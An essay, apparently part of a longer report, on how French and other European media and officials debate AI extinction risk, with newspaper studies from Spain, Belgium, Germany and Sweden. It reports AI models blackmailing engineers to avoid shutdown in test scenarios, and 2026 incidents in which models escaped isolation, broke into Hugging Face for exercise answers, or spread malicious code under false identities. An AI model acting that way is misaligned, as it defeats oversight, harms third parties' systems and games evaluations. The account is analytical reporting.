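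French official opinion was similar. *Our AI*, published in March 2024 by the government's Artificial Intelligence Commission, rejected "horror scenarios" and stated that "today's AI systems will not lead to the end of humanity". Anne Bouverot, who co-chaired the commission, made her remark about science fiction at the Paris summit eleven months later. The commission's fifteen members included Mensch, Yann LeCun, Cédric O and the engineer Luc Julia, as well as academics and a trade unionist. Later in 2024, the Sénat website's summary of a parliamentary report said that AI fed "angoisses irrationnelles" (irrational anxieties) as much as excessive expectations.

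Several of the best-known French sceptics worked on the same report, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had reached it separately.

### "Still science fiction"

The science-fiction argument has three premises:

1. AI could threaten humanity only if it acted against its makers' wishes and could resist attempts to stop it.
2. No existing system can do that, and nobody knows how to build one that could.
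3. Governments shouldn't make policy about machines that nobody knows how to build.

LeCun has done the most to defend the second premise. In June 2023 he told reporters in Paris that the idea of AI taking over the world projected human nature onto machines, and he called fears for humanity "preposterously ridiculous". That October he told the *Financial Times* that the debate was premature until someone designed a system that could learn as well as a cat. A year later he told the *Wall Street Journal* that the threat was "complete B.S."

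A technical argument underlies these remarks. LeCun thinks that language models, which learn mostly from text, lack lasting memory, the ability to plan and a good understanding of the physical world. He expects machines to surpass humans eventually, but thinks engineers will be able to build limits into the machines' objectives. He also thinks that the desire to dominate evolved in social animals, so a machine wouldn't have it by default.

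Luc Julia, who helped create the technology behind Apple's voice assistant Siri, is more dismissive. His 2019 book, *L'intelligence artificielle n'existe pas* ("Artificial intelligence does not exist"), treats AI as a collection of tools that people control. In June 2025, when he was Renault's chief scientist, he made a similar case to a Senate committee. Thibaut Giraud, a philosopher who makes popular videos, then published a long list of factual errors in the testimony. The errors are a reason not to rely on Julia's authority, which in the French media comes largely from his work on Siri, but they don't show that AI is dangerous.

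The usual reply to LeCun is that a machine doesn't need a desire to dominate, since almost any goal gives it a reason to avoid being switched off. Geoffrey Hinton made a similar argument against LeCun in a July 2025 interview, summarised in Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025). He pointed out that language models had already tried to blackmail engineers to avoid a shutdown. These attempts took place in fictional scenarios that researchers had written to test the models. Hinton's personal estimate was a 20% chance of catastrophic harm to humanity within 20 years, a category that includes outcomes short of extinction.

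Yoshua Bengio warned a French audience about the threats from AI in an interview of over an hour with HugoDécrypte, a journalist whose online videos have a large young following. Stellar Moments' summary, *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), dates the interview to 25 January. According to the summary, he sorted the threats into types, argued that governments were running out of time, and explained why "just unplug it" wouldn't work. The general objection to unplugging is that a program able to copy itself onto other computers would keep running on them. In February, Daou's *Safety vs Innovation?* (2026) found the divergence between Bengio and LeCun more interesting than anything they agreed on. They shared a prize for the same research, so a lack of understanding of neural networks doesn't explain their disagreement.

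Hinton and Mensch met in public on 8 June 2026, the date listed in the events calendar of Ifri, the French institute of international relations. Ifri's announcement, *AI and Systemic Risks*, described the subject as anticipating and managing "systemic risks" on an international scale. It mentioned vulnerable infrastructure, the balance of power between nations and the lack of tools for governing AI, but not extinction. "Systemic risks" is vague enough for both men to accept, since it would cover both an attack on a power grid and Europe's dependence on three American companies. Two days later, however, Mensch was in the news for accusing his American rivals of "fear marketing".

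In *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026), published on 30 October, the French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, described two series of accidents from that summer. In the first, between 9 and 13 July, OpenAI models got around the protections that were supposed to isolate them from the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a Franco-American platform for sharing AI models, to look for the answers to an exercise they had been given. In the second, versions of Anthropic's Claude that also weren't supposed to have internet access entered a company's systems without permission and tried to distribute malicious code using false identities.

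Barrot concluded that models can act outside the framework their designers intended, and that when they do, they are "une menace bien réelle" (a very real threat). He added that it would be naive to assume governments knew about every incident. Barrot was digital minister in 2023, when France was resisting binding rules for the most powerful models, so his article marks a considerable change of tone.

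In *L'IA hors de sa boîte* ("AI out of its box"), Ifri researcher Benjamin Pajot (2026) blames the Hugging Face incident mainly on OpenAI's inadequate security settings, and argues that the company shifted its responsibility onto the AI. He had already studied AI risk as strategic rhetoric in *Les risques de l'IA* (Pajot, 2024).

Both men can be right. Poor security, for which OpenAI is responsible, explains how the models could get out, but not why they searched somebody else's servers for the answers to an exercise. Nobody had asked them to, and this is close to the behaviour Hinton and Bengio had predicted, in which a system with an ordinary goal takes a harmful step because it helps achieve that goal.

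The incidents are a serious problem for the second premise. They don't show that AI can kill everyone, or even that it could resist a determined attempt to switch it off, since the models were trying to get exam answers and people stopped them. LeCun could also say that his comparison with a cat concerned learning about the physical world, which the incidents didn't test, but a system can break into a server without understanding the physical world as well as a cat does. Anyone still making the argument in late 2026 has to explain which missing ability separates these accidents from a disaster, and why developers won't supply it soon.

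The third premise was always the weakest, because governments regularly plan for things that haven't happened, such as a meltdown at a particular reactor. Even the commission limited its reassurance to "today's" systems, and Mensch said "still", both of which imply that the answer could change.

Hinton has since said he expects an AI "Chernobyl" in 2026 or 2027, a giant failure of electricity or banking, according to *Et si le monde se portait mieux sans IA ?* ("What if the world were better off without AI?"), published on the French site Clubic (Loupia, 2026). If nothing of the kind has happened by the end of 2027, there will be less reason to trust his forecasts. Such a failure wouldn't settle the question of extinction, though, because a country can recover from one.

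### Distraction from present harms

Mensch calls the warnings "distraction tactics" because he thinks they divert attention from the political power of American chatbots. AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin-based campaign group that investigates automated decisions, makes the same complaint but is worried about discrimination, deepfakes and polluted information, whoever causes them.

Kayser-Bril (2026) makes AlgorithmWatch's case more fully in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*. He begins in December 1953, when American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and decided to answer evidence against smoking by asking for more research. He argues that AI companies have found a better strategy than asking for more evidence of current harm. He says they talk about a possible future harm so large that current ones look minor, and present themselves as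 the only people who can control it.

Kayser-Bril's evidence is mostly about timing. Official lists of AI risks, such as an American one from 2016 and a European one from 2021, didn't include the collapse of society. In March 2023, Elon Musk and others called for a moratorium on new language models, but none of the executives among them observed it. The statement on extinction followed in May. In September, Ursula von der Leyen repeated its words, then praised the "voluntary rules" that American companies had designed. According to Kayser-Bril, she was pushing a few months later to weaken much of the AI Act.

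The argument that extinction warnings distract from present harms assumes that attention is limited, so that more for extinction means less for discrimination. This is certainly true of a front page. The argument also assumes that the warnings actually drew some attention away from present harms or weakened legal protection against them. The history of the AI Act mostly suggests that they didn't.

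In late 2023, companies and governments attacked the draft AI Act's duties on developers of general-purpose models, the rules that came closest to dealing with extinction risk. France, Germany and Italy led the opposition with arguments about European companies, and the final Act kept the duties in a weaker form. The campaign did not target the rules on present harms from high-risk systems, such as hiring software and credit scoring, and these stayed in the law. If fear of extinction had been driving the negotiations, the duties on general-purpose models should have fared better than the rules on present harms. The Digital Omnibus later postponed the rules on high-risk systems, but in the name of competitiveness.

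The Paris summit also fits the argument poorly. The organisers moved extinction risk off the main stage, but Ó hÉigeartaigh found the discussion of present harms muted as well. The organisers seem to have given the time to investment instead.

In 2025 Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists in Zurich, published three survey experiments in which 10,800 participants read headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits. People who read about catastrophe became more worried about it but no less worried about immediate harms, which already concerned them more. This makes the simplest version of the argument, that worrying about catastrophe makes people worry less about immediate harms, unlikely. But the experiments tested ordinary readers for a short time, so they can't show whether catastrophic risks displace immediate harms when an editor has limited space or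 a minister has limited time.

The comparison with tobacco has a problem too. Cigarette makers denied their product was dangerous when independent scientists said it was, whereas some AI companies agree with independent scientists such as Bengio about the danger. Kayser-Bril notes that even the nuclear industry always played down its risks, and he takes this to show how original the new strategy is. It could equally show that frightening the public is bad for business, in which case companies have less reason to do it insincerely. The tobacco industry's favourite request, for more evidence before acting, is now more common among people who doubt extinction risk.

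Still, Kayser-Bril is right that politicians praised voluntary commitments while they talked about the end of civilisation, and that such commitments are a poor answer to either kind of harm. The replies tend to skip this point. He thinks the executives probably just noticed that the story worked, and that journalists found it easier to tell than one about statistical bias, so he doesn't insist on a conspiracy.

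### Whose interests the warnings serve

The third argument became more common after September 2026, when a resignation at Anthropic brought extinction back into the news. On 1 October, NVO, the magazine of the CGT, one of France's largest trade unions, published Clément Pouré's *Pourquoi l'IA ne va pas tous nous tuer d'ici 10 ans* (2026). The full headline translates as "Why AI isn't going to kill us all within 10 years (and why the tech bosses want to frighten us)". The article's summary calls the danger a belief that research "tirelessly" refutes, and argues that this belief lets the technology giants steer democratic debate and influence how their industry is regulated.

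The headline denies a claim that wasn't in the best-known warning. According to *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026), Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making AI act as its developers intend) at Anthropic, had put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%. Someone who believes the right figure is 11% also expects AI not to kill us all within ten years, but thinks an 89% chance of survival isn't good enough. Research hasn't refuted the danger, since some of the world's leading AI researchers are warning about it, but it hasn't established Hubinger's figure either.

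French reports made the estimate sound slightly different. Saillofest (2026), in *L'appel d'un ingénieur pour ralentir le développement de l'IA*, placed the danger "dans les prochaines années" (in the coming years), which sounds sooner than a decade. A few days later, Euronews presented the subject as a contest between two camps under the French headline *Les alarmistes face aux partisans* (2026) ("The alarmists against the supporters"). The English version paired "doomers" with "boosters", which are both mocking names, while only "alarmistes" is insulting in the French.

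NVO argues, roughly, that technology companies talk about extinction because doing so makes their products seem powerful and gives them a say in the rules, and that the public can therefore ignore such talk. Pajot makes a more careful version of the argument, in which the sudden agreement among large companies on a pause and regulation carries a risk of regulatory capture, meaning rules that end up serving the companies they are supposed to restrain. In October 2023, LeCun accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of attempting regulatory capture. He worked for their competitor Meta at the time.

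Pouré writes about bosses and Kayser-Bril about "Big AI", so these arguments don't require the sovereignty frame. Critics use that frame when they object that the companies are *American*, as Mensch does, and it changes who is under suspicion. If large companies can't be trusted to describe the risks of their own products, neither can Mistral, so it can join the accusers only when the objection is about nationality.

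The union magazine and the business world therefore reach the same conclusion for conflicting reasons. NVO suspects employers of using fear to escape democratic control, which suggests stricter public rules for all of them. In Fortune's account for business readers, Mensch dismisses superintelligence and asks for a European company strong enough to compete. The two sides agree mainly about who is issuing the warnings, and they would disagree over almost any law that followed. Readers who saw both might mistakenly think that left and right had independently found the warnings false.

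The left-wing and commercial categories overlap somewhat. Business Today's *AI Will Change How The Economy Is Run* (2026) reports a speech in New Delhi in which Mensch attacked the concentration of power in a few corporations and said that AI should serve citizens rather than dominance or surveillance. Most of this is similar to what NVO argues. Franzen, writing for the American business site VentureBeat, is less worried about extinction than about people using AI to oppress and kill others, which is closer to a left-wing reason than to a commercial one.

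Does a commercial interest count against a claim? It should at least count equally against everyone who has one.

| Speaker | View of extinction risk | What the speaker stands to gain or lose |
|---|---|---|
| Altman and Amodei | A real danger | An aura of power and perhaps favourable rules, but also limits on their own models |
| Mensch | Science fiction | Fewer limits on open-weight models, and customers who fear American suppliers more than AI |
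| Jensen Huang, head of Nvidia | A "total absurdity" | Chip sales, which a slowdown would reduce |
| Jacob Coxon, formerly of Anthropic | The companies are gambling with people's lives | Gave up a job |
| Hinton and Bengio | A real danger | No AI products to sell, though Bengio's safety institute needs donors and both gain attention |

Huang's remark, reported in French in *L'idée que l'IA pourrait mettre fin à l'humanité est une absurdité totale*, shows that not all American commercial interests favour promoting fear of AI. Nvidia supplies nearly everyone in the industry and is worth more when they train bigger models. It also owns shares in Mistral, so France's champion and one of America's richest companies have the same interest on this question.

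Mensch complains that the people with the tools of influence "just so happen" to talk about extreme risks, but the same complaint applies to him. The danger he considers real, American chatbots manipulating voters, is one that customers can reduce by buying from Mistral. He still has a good point, whatever his commercial interest, because a chatbot that hundreds of millions of people consult could plainly affect an election.

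A hypothetical example shows how much a speaker's financial interest should matter. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that AI is as dangerous as the warnings claim. A chief executive who profits from warnings might issue one with a probability of 90% if the danger were real and 60% if it weren't. Hearing the warning should then raise the reader's estimate to about 14%. If a chief executive who profits from reassurance had a 90% chance of offering it when the danger wasn't real and a 60% chance when it was, hearing it should lower the estimate from 10% to about 7%. Both statements are weak evidence for what they claim. Either would be evidence for the opposite only if the speaker were more likely to make it when it was false.

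By the same arithmetic, a statement is stronger evidence if the speaker gives something up to make it. If an employee were ten times as likely to resign in protest over a real danger as over an imaginary one, the resignation would raise the estimate to about 53%. But this overstates Coxon's case. The big laboratories employ thousands of people, so somebody would probably resign even over a false alarm, and newspapers report the employee who leaves in protest but not those who stay because they think the danger is exaggerated.

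But Coxon's criticism weakens NVO's explanation. He had worked at OpenAI before Anthropic, and Franzen quotes him as saying that "neither company is acting responsibly". If bosses invent the danger to protect themselves, it is odd that their own staff use it to accuse them. Amodei's record is also mixed. In June he called for the state to be able to block dangerous models, and a day later the American government forced Anthropic to withdraw its best ones. He presumably wanted a fairer procedure, but a company that cared only about sales would have been unwise to suggest giving the state that power.

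In January 2026 Mensch told students that AI had only a minor role to play in a range of professions and sciences, according to École polytechnique, and he distanced Mistral from the "technosolutionism" of the American west coast. He sells AI and gains nothing by saying what it can't do, which suggests that his doubts about superintelligence are sincere and that he would probably hold them even without a rival in California.

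So the speakers' interests are weak evidence about the danger itself, but they matter much more in judging the proposed remedies. When Amodei asks for cooperation to "pace" the most advanced AI, or Mensch asks for lighter rules on models like his, readers can reasonably ask who would write the rules and which companies could afford to follow them. Pajot's warning about regulatory capture is useful here and holds even if the danger is real.

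### Restraint and the lead

President Macron made a version of the fourth argument in Toulouse in December 2023, days after negotiators had agreed on the AI Act. Europe could regulate faster and more strictly than its rivals, he said, but it would end up regulating things that it no longer produced or invented. Applied to extinction risk, the argument is:

1. Europe can restrain only its own developers.
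2. American and Chinese developers would carry on regardless.
3. Dependence on them would be worse for Europe than whatever danger its own developers add.

Of the four, this argument relies most heavily on the sovereignty and competitiveness frames. The AI commission's report shows how the vocabulary of risk can be used within these frames. Europe must rise to the challenge of AI, the commission wrote, or risk "losing the control of our future". Here, losing control means that the Americans and the Chinese would control AI, whereas in a text about extinction it would mean that people no longer controlled it. The commission therefore recommends building more AI, with public investment of €5 billion a year for five years.

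A June 2026 study for the Institut Jacques Delors, a pro-European think tank, uses "control" in the other sense, to mean that humans stay in charge of AI. *Révolution des technologies de l'intelligence artificielle à l'horizon 2035* (Barichella, 2026) argues for regulation and limits to ensure this. The title page has the phrase "garder le contrôle" (keep control), but the summary has "reprendre le contrôle" (take back control), which leaves it unclear whether the study holds that humans still have control.

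Even if all three premises are true, they have no bearing on how likely extinction is. Someone who put the risk at 50% could accept all three and conclude that Europe can't solve the problem alone. The argument counts only against a halt by Europe on its own, which the main French groups that take extinction risk seriously don't propose. Pause IA, the French branch of the PauseAI movement, wants an international pause. The Centre pour la sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA), a Paris non-profit, helped to organise a call in September 2025 for an international agreement on "red lines" that no developer may cross. More than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates, signed the call.

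The commission wanted something similar, though people who cite its line about horror scenarios rarely mention this. It proposed a World AI Organization that would set binding standards for AI systems and decide how to audit them. It also listed regulating too late among Europe's past mistakes.

The first premise is also doubtful. The AI Act applies to American models sold in Europe, and the makers of advanced chips need ASML's machines. If Europe really wanted to slow everyone down, it would have a powerful tool, though an expensive one to use. But ASML depends on American parts, and the US government already has a large say in where its machines go.

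The second premise is weaker now than it was in 2024. On 14 September 2026, Euronews ran the headline *Les géants de l'IA appellent à freiner par crainte d'une dérive* (2026) ("AI giants call for a slowdown for fear of things going wrong"). If the leading companies mean it, restraint would no longer be a purely European sacrifice. But a call for a slowdown may not lead to one, and Kayser-Bril's account of the 2023 moratorium is a good reason to wait for action. Each company may also sincerely want a slowdown and still refuse to go first. Macron's argument then applies to companies as much as to countries, and the solution is an agreement with checks, which no chief executive can provide alone.

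The third premise depends on the unargued assumption that the danger is small. If a Californian model killed everyone, it would also end French sovereignty. A government that cares about sovereignty therefore has a strong reason to care about the safety of foreign models. France acted on that reason in September, when it used its presidency of the UN Security Council to call Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue, the French head of Hugging Face, before the Council on the 23rd. Barrot describes the meeting as the first stage of an "irreversible" effort to regulate AI internationally, which he says will take time. The red lines campaign had asked governments for an agreement by the end of 2026.

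## How coverage differs in other continental countries

French newspapers cover AI largely through ministers and companies. Spanish newspapers do much the same when they write about AI's risks, but Belgium's leading French-language daily relies more on academics, and in Sweden academics write more opinion articles about AI than politicians or executives do. It is harder to tell whether the sovereignty frame is as common outside France, because researchers have hardly counted it. One exception is the study of Spanish coverage of the AI Act, which found sovereignty in only about 1% of passages.

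### Fourteen risks in four newspapers

For *Rethinking the Relation between Media and Their Audience*, González-Arias and López-García (2024) read all 290 texts that mentioned AI in four newspapers in January 2024: 91 in *Le Figaro*, 86 in Spain's *El País*, 82 in Belgium's *Le Soir* and 31 in Portugal's *Público*. They marked each statement about a risk that AI poses to people, sorted the risks into fourteen categories and noted who was speaking. The figures for risks are percentages of each newspaper's risk statements.

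| Risk | *El País* | *Público* | *Le Soir* | *Le Figaro* | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulation of public opinion | 25 | 16 | 10 | 42 | 25 |
| General disarray and uncertainty | 22 | 12 | 8 | 2 | 13 |
| Misappropriation of content | 11 | 24 | 10 | 10 | 13 |
| Job disruption | 16 | 4 | 10 | 10 | 12 |
| Loss of privacy and security | 4 | 12 | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Increased inequality | 8 | 12 | 10 | 2 | 7 |
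| Manipulation of desires and feelings | 1 | 0 | 13 | 10 | 6 |
| Predominance of economic interests | 1 | 8 | 13 | 2 | 5 |
| Errors ("hallucinations") | 1 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| More deaths in armed conflicts | 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Bias and discrimination | 3 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Environmental damage | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Loss of cognitive abilities | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Lack of transparency | 1 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 2 |

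Events around that month explain part of the table. The World Economic Forum had just ranked disinformation among the most serious global risks, in a year when billions of people could vote. The *New York Times* had just sued OpenAI for training its models on the newspaper's articles, the kind of dispute *Público* wrote about most.

The category "general disarray and uncertainty" groups statements that AI threatens human survival with comparisons to nuclear bombs and worries about the contest between the United States and China. It made up 22% of the risk statements in *El País* and 2% in *Le Figaro*.

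Dependence on foreign technology is also missing, though the four newspapers may still have covered it. González-Arias and López-García looked for risks to people, so an article about France relying on American suppliers would count only if the writer explained how this could hurt someone. They point out that none of the risks they found was specific to one country.

These percentages are based on few statements. González-Arias and López-García report 271 risk statements, but their percentages fit a total of about 192: 79 in *El País*, 48 in *Le Figaro*, 40 in *Le Soir* and 25 in *Público*. By that count, the 42% for *Le Figaro* is 20 statements and the 2% is one. The gap between *Le Figaro* and the other three on manipulation is still bigger than chance would normally produce, although several statements may come from the same article.

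The newspapers also differed in whom they quoted:

| Who describes the risk (%) | *El País* | *Público* | *Le Soir* | *Le Figaro* | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author of the text | 32 | 45 | 27 | 40 | 35 |
| Researcher or expert | 22 | 32 | 38 | 19 | 26 |
| Public or international institution | 18 | 5 | 24 | 9 | 15 |
| Politician | 12 | 9 | 0 | 17 | 10 |
| Technology company | 9 | 0 | 8 | 11 | 8 |
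| Readers, anonymous or religious voices | 4 | 5 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Foreign press and news agencies | 3 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 3 |

Politicians and technology companies together account for 28% of the voices in *Le Figaro* and 8% in *Le Soir*. This fits what Tsimpoukis found in French newspapers before 2022.

González-Arias and López-García conclude that national contexts significantly influence how the press presents AI's risks. Their sample can't support this, because *Le Figaro* is the only conservative newspaper of the four and the others are progressive or centre-left, so the differences could be political. They had wanted to use *Le Monde*, but it wasn't in their database. Tsimpoukis found that *Le Monde* wrote about AI in language closer to *Libération* than to *Le Figaro*, so including it might have made France look more like Spain. González-Arias and López-García also suggest that France's larger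 technology industry could explain the concern about manipulation, but it isn't obvious why having more AI companies would make a newspaper worry about disinformation.

### The AI anxiety index

Sanguinetti and Palomo (2024), in *An Alien in the Newsroom*, compared national and regional newspapers before and after the release of ChatGPT. They collected 1,682 headlines about AI from June 2022 to May 2023, from one national and one regional newspaper in each of five countries. France's were *Le Monde* and *Ouest-France*, and Germany's were the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* and the *Münchner Merkur*. They measured what they call AI anxiety, the unease that a headline conveys by presenting AI as something alien, opaque and independent of humans. The index works as follows:

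1. Software records features of each headline. For example, it checks whether AI is the one acting, whether the verb describes something humans do, whether the headline mentions a danger, and whether it refers to the future. It also looks for questions and pronouns, and counts the names of people, places and organisations. Fewer names mean more anxiety.
2. Sanguinetti and Palomo keep nine features and convert them to a common scale.
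3. A statistical technique called principal component analysis looks for features that tend to vary together and combines them into three scores.
4. They add up the three scores and convert the result to a scale from 0 to 10.

A made-up headline such as "AI will decide who gets your job. Are you ready?" would score high because AI is the subject of a future-tense verb usually used for people, and the headline contains a question and a pronoun but no name. "Hospital in Vigo tests software that reads X-rays" would score low.

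The number of headlines rose from 273 in the six months before ChatGPT to 1,409 in the six months after. The anxiety index rose by 10.59% overall, but while it rose by 61.41% in the regional newspapers, it fell by 6.82% in the national ones. It fell by 9.10% in *Le Monde* and by 19.66% in the *Frankfurter Allgemeine*. *El País* was the only national newspaper in which it rose, by 12.94%.

Sanguinetti and Palomo think the regional newspapers were less prepared. The *Münchner Merkur* published 37.6 times as many AI headlines as before, so reporters who had rarely covered the subject had to write about it often. Headlines in the regional press more often presented AI as the actor, described it with human verbs and mentioned dangers, and they included fewer names. In the national press, six of the nine features declined. The three that increased were pronouns, simple wording and references to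 the future or to uncertainty, which Sanguinetti and Palomo associate mainly with clickbait.

Their explanation is plausible, but the figure of 61.41% probably exaggerates the change. They give individual results for four of the five regional newspapers, which rose by 16% to 59%, all less than the group as a whole. The most likely reason is a change in the mix of newspapers. *La Voz de Galicia*, the calmest of all ten, published 79 AI headlines before ChatGPT. The growth rates imply that this was about 77% of the regional total, and that its share then fell to about 32% because the others' AI coverage grew faster. If *La Voz* always scored 2 and the other regional newspapers always scored 4, this shift alone would raise the regional average by 37%.

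The index's nine features also aren't very consistent with one another (their reliability is 0.587, and researchers usually want at least 0.7). The scale's zero comes from the conversion and doesn't mean an absence of anxiety, so a 61% rise in the index doesn't mean 61% more anxiety.

Sanguinetti and Palomo also assume that describing AI as autonomous is a misconception. This assumption was easier to defend in 2023. An accurate headline about the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 would present AI as the actor and mention a danger, so it would add to the newspaper's anxiety score.

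The index gives only limited information about France. *Le Monde* was among the three calmest newspapers, but *Ouest-France* published too few AI headlines for a reliable result.

### Who raises and who plays down the risks in Spain

Spain has the most detailed evidence on how newspapers wrote about AI's dangers in the year after ChatGPT. García-Orosa, González-Arias and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in the public debate*, collected 2,705 texts from six Spanish news outlets, published between December 2022 and November 2023. They searched them for the word *riesgo* (risk) and found 547 statements that specified who or what AI might harm:

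| What is at risk | Statements | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Civilisation and humanity | 152 | 27.7% |
| Individuals | 145 | 26.5% |
| The economy | 98 | 17.9% |
| Social groups | 57 | 10.4% |
| Institutions | 47 | 8.6% |
| Technical systems and infrastructure | 44 | 8.0% |
| The environment | 5 | 0.9% |

The first category is broader than extinction, since it includes autonomous weapons, disinformation campaigns and espionage. Even so, the contrast is large with coverage of the AI Act, where existential or philosophical risk made up less than 1% of the passages labelled by theme. Both results can be right, because a journalist explaining a law describes what it covers, while a search for the word "risk" picks up articles in which somebody gives a warning.

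Sovereignty comes up here in the category of risks to institutions, when writers warn that technology monopolies could erode state power. That category also includes disinformation and cyberattacks, so the share for sovereignty must be below 8.6%. The search would miss an article about Spain's dependence on American technology if the writer didn't use the word "risk".

Almost two-thirds of the statements about civilisation and humanity appeared in April, May and November 2023. García-Orosa and colleagues connect these peaks with the open letter calling for a pause, the statement on extinction and the Bletchley summit. The dates of the letter and the summit fit well, but the extinction statement came out on 30 May, too late to explain most of that month's mentions.

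Journalists made 28.6% of the contributions to this debate, governments and regulators 25.6%, businesses 21.5%, academics and experts 15.9%, the public 4.6% and non-governmental organisations 3.8%. Government voices were most frequent in November and business voices in May. In an earlier study of how the Spanish press discussed the ethics of AI, González-Arias and López-García (2025) found that large technology companies led the discussion and politicians played a limited part. The findings may differ because journalists turn to companies on ethics and to officials on risk, but the two studies also used different texts.

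García-Orosa and colleagues then looked at the arguments of "amplifiers", who stress the risks of AI, and "mitigators", who play them down. In several Spanish articles, critics suspected the amplifiers of self-interest, saying that companies such as OpenAI preferred politicians to discuss a distant apocalypse instead of laws that could limit their business now. Émile Torres, who studies ideas about human extinction, said that the focus on AI gave the companies building it "a kind of free pass". Another article suggested that Elon Musk had signed the call for a pause to gain time for his own AI company.

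The mitigators said superhuman AI didn't exist, that warnings about it had no scientific basis, or that the risks were real but manageable. Some said AI would help defend people against AI. Nick Clegg of Meta compared the fear to earlier panics about radio and the bicycle.

Most of these arguments also circulate in France, but different people make them. The best-known mitigators there include Arthur Mensch, who runs an AI company, and Yann LeCun. In the Spanish articles, most of the prominent names are foreign, and some of the quotations come from an article by two *Wall Street Journal* reporters. The Spaniard among the mitigators is Óscar Cordón, a professor in Granada. He used a comparison from Andrew Ng, an AI researcher in California, saying that worrying about superintelligence now was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. None of the arguments García-Orosa and colleagues quote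 depends on Spain or Europe having its own AI, but Mensch has used the case against American warnings to argue for a European champion.

The articles exposed Spanish readers to the suspicion that companies were promoting fear for their own benefit. They don't show that the suspicion was correct, and García-Orosa and colleagues have no separate evidence of the companies' motives.

### Who speaks in German-language and Swedish newspapers

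Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker (2025), in *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence*, studied one quality newspaper and one tabloid each from Switzerland, Germany, Britain and the United States. The German-language ones were the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, *Bild*, the *Tages-Anzeiger* and *Blick*. Eleven people coded 1,588 articles from November 2020 to November 2022, recording each frame and who used it. Zai and colleagues published only combined results, which don't show how the Swiss or German newspapers differed from the American ones.

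Journalists themselves supplied 62.6% of the frames, compared with 13.4% from business people, 11.5% from scientists and 3.2% from politicians. The most common frame (35.5%) presented AI either as progress or as a concrete danger to progress, and the positive version was much more frequent. Ethics was the least common of the six frames. Like business people, politicians mostly described AI as progress that would bring economic benefits.

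Zai and colleagues put both national strength and dependence on other countries into a frame called "economic consequences", which made up 13.1% of the total. That frame also covers job losses and productivity, so sovereignty and competitiveness together made up less than 13.1% in these newspapers, at least before ChatGPT.

They also ran the same articles through software that recognises names, and politicians' share of the voices rose from 3.2% to 32.8%. The software counted politicians whom an article only mentioned, and it missed most journalists, who seldom name themselves in their own articles. Tsimpoukis's map of names in French coverage was made with similar software, so it may also exaggerate how often politicians got to speak.

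*Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) studied opinion articles in leading Swedish newspapers instead of news. It found 74 from 2000 to October 2023 that were really about AI. The number rose sharply after the release of ChatGPT.

| Authors | Long-term risk | Short-term risk | No risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academics | 8 | 14 | 9 | 31 |
| Industry | 1 | 6 | 9 | 15 |
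| Industry and academia together | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Non-governmental organisations | 0 | 5 | 4 | 10 |
| Politicians | 0 | 3 | 9 | 14 |

(Only the academics' row adds up to its published total.)

"Long-term risk" here means hypothetical dangers and threats to humanity's existence. None of the politicians or computer scientists made such a risk a central argument. The academics who did came mostly from mathematics, economics and philosophy. One mathematician wrote four of the articles, so a single persistent professor can visibly affect the debate in a small country.

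Bruinsma and colleagues classed a December 2022 article as "no risk" even though it argued that Sweden had to invest to avoid falling behind other countries. This is the competitiveness frame, and its supporters would call falling behind a risk. Some of the politicians' nine "no risk" articles may use the same frame, but the published results aren't detailed enough to check. The three coders divided the articles among themselves, so there is no measure of how often they would have agreed.

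### What takes Mistral's place

The differences described so far come from imperfect counts. The ones below come from individual articles and events in 2025 and 2026, so they can only suggest what form the sovereignty frame takes in each country. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) is the widest international comparison, covering 27 countries, but it doesn't help much here because it used only articles in English, which leaves out most of what people on the continent read.

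In **Germany**, Aleph Alpha was a possible equivalent of Mistral, and the two companies lobbied together against rules for foundation models in 2023. In 2024 Aleph Alpha stopped trying to compete with the largest general-purpose models. Industrial companies have since taken over much of its role. In November 2025, the month of the Berlin summit on digital sovereignty, Deutsche Telekom and Nvidia announced a €1 billion AI data centre in Munich for German industry, with a German operator and American chips.

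The idea of a specifically German AI is older than these companies. Zai and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Köstler and Ossewaarde that identified a "German AI" frame in political and media texts. The study also found the accusation that the government was invoking ethics merely to calm public doubts about its AI strategy.

German outlets can also treat sovereignty as a French concern, as Kulturaustausch did in its headline about France and the "digital colony" after the Berlin summit. German researchers worried about dependence when Washington restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026, but one of them also said that Mistral had fallen far behind. People in Germany can say this freely, while a French politician could hardly say it about France's national champion.

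**Italy** has AI developers, but none with Mistral's political role. The business site Startmag presented Mistral as Europe's representative in a report on the company's data centres, but the headline called it "the French Mistral". A French newspaper wouldn't need the adjective, which reminds Italian readers that a European champion can also be a foreign company.

The Italian institution best known in AI news is probably the data protection authority, which temporarily blocked ChatGPT in 2023 and ordered a block on the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek in January 2025. Reporters could treat the DeepSeek decision as a sovereignty story without an Italian company to support, because the fear was about where Italians' personal data would go and who could use it. In this version of the sovereignty story, the remedy is enforcing the law, while French writers who make the overregulation claim often present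 the law as part of the problem.

In **Spain**, coverage of AI sovereignty draws partly on public research and language. In January 2025 the government presented ALIA, a family of open AI models from the public Barcelona Supercomputing Center. The models cover Spanish and the country's other official languages, Catalan, Basque and Galician. Journalists can therefore write about ALIA as a way to reduce dependence on models trained mostly on English, without asking whether it can beat OpenAI, a question reporters ask about every new Mistral model.

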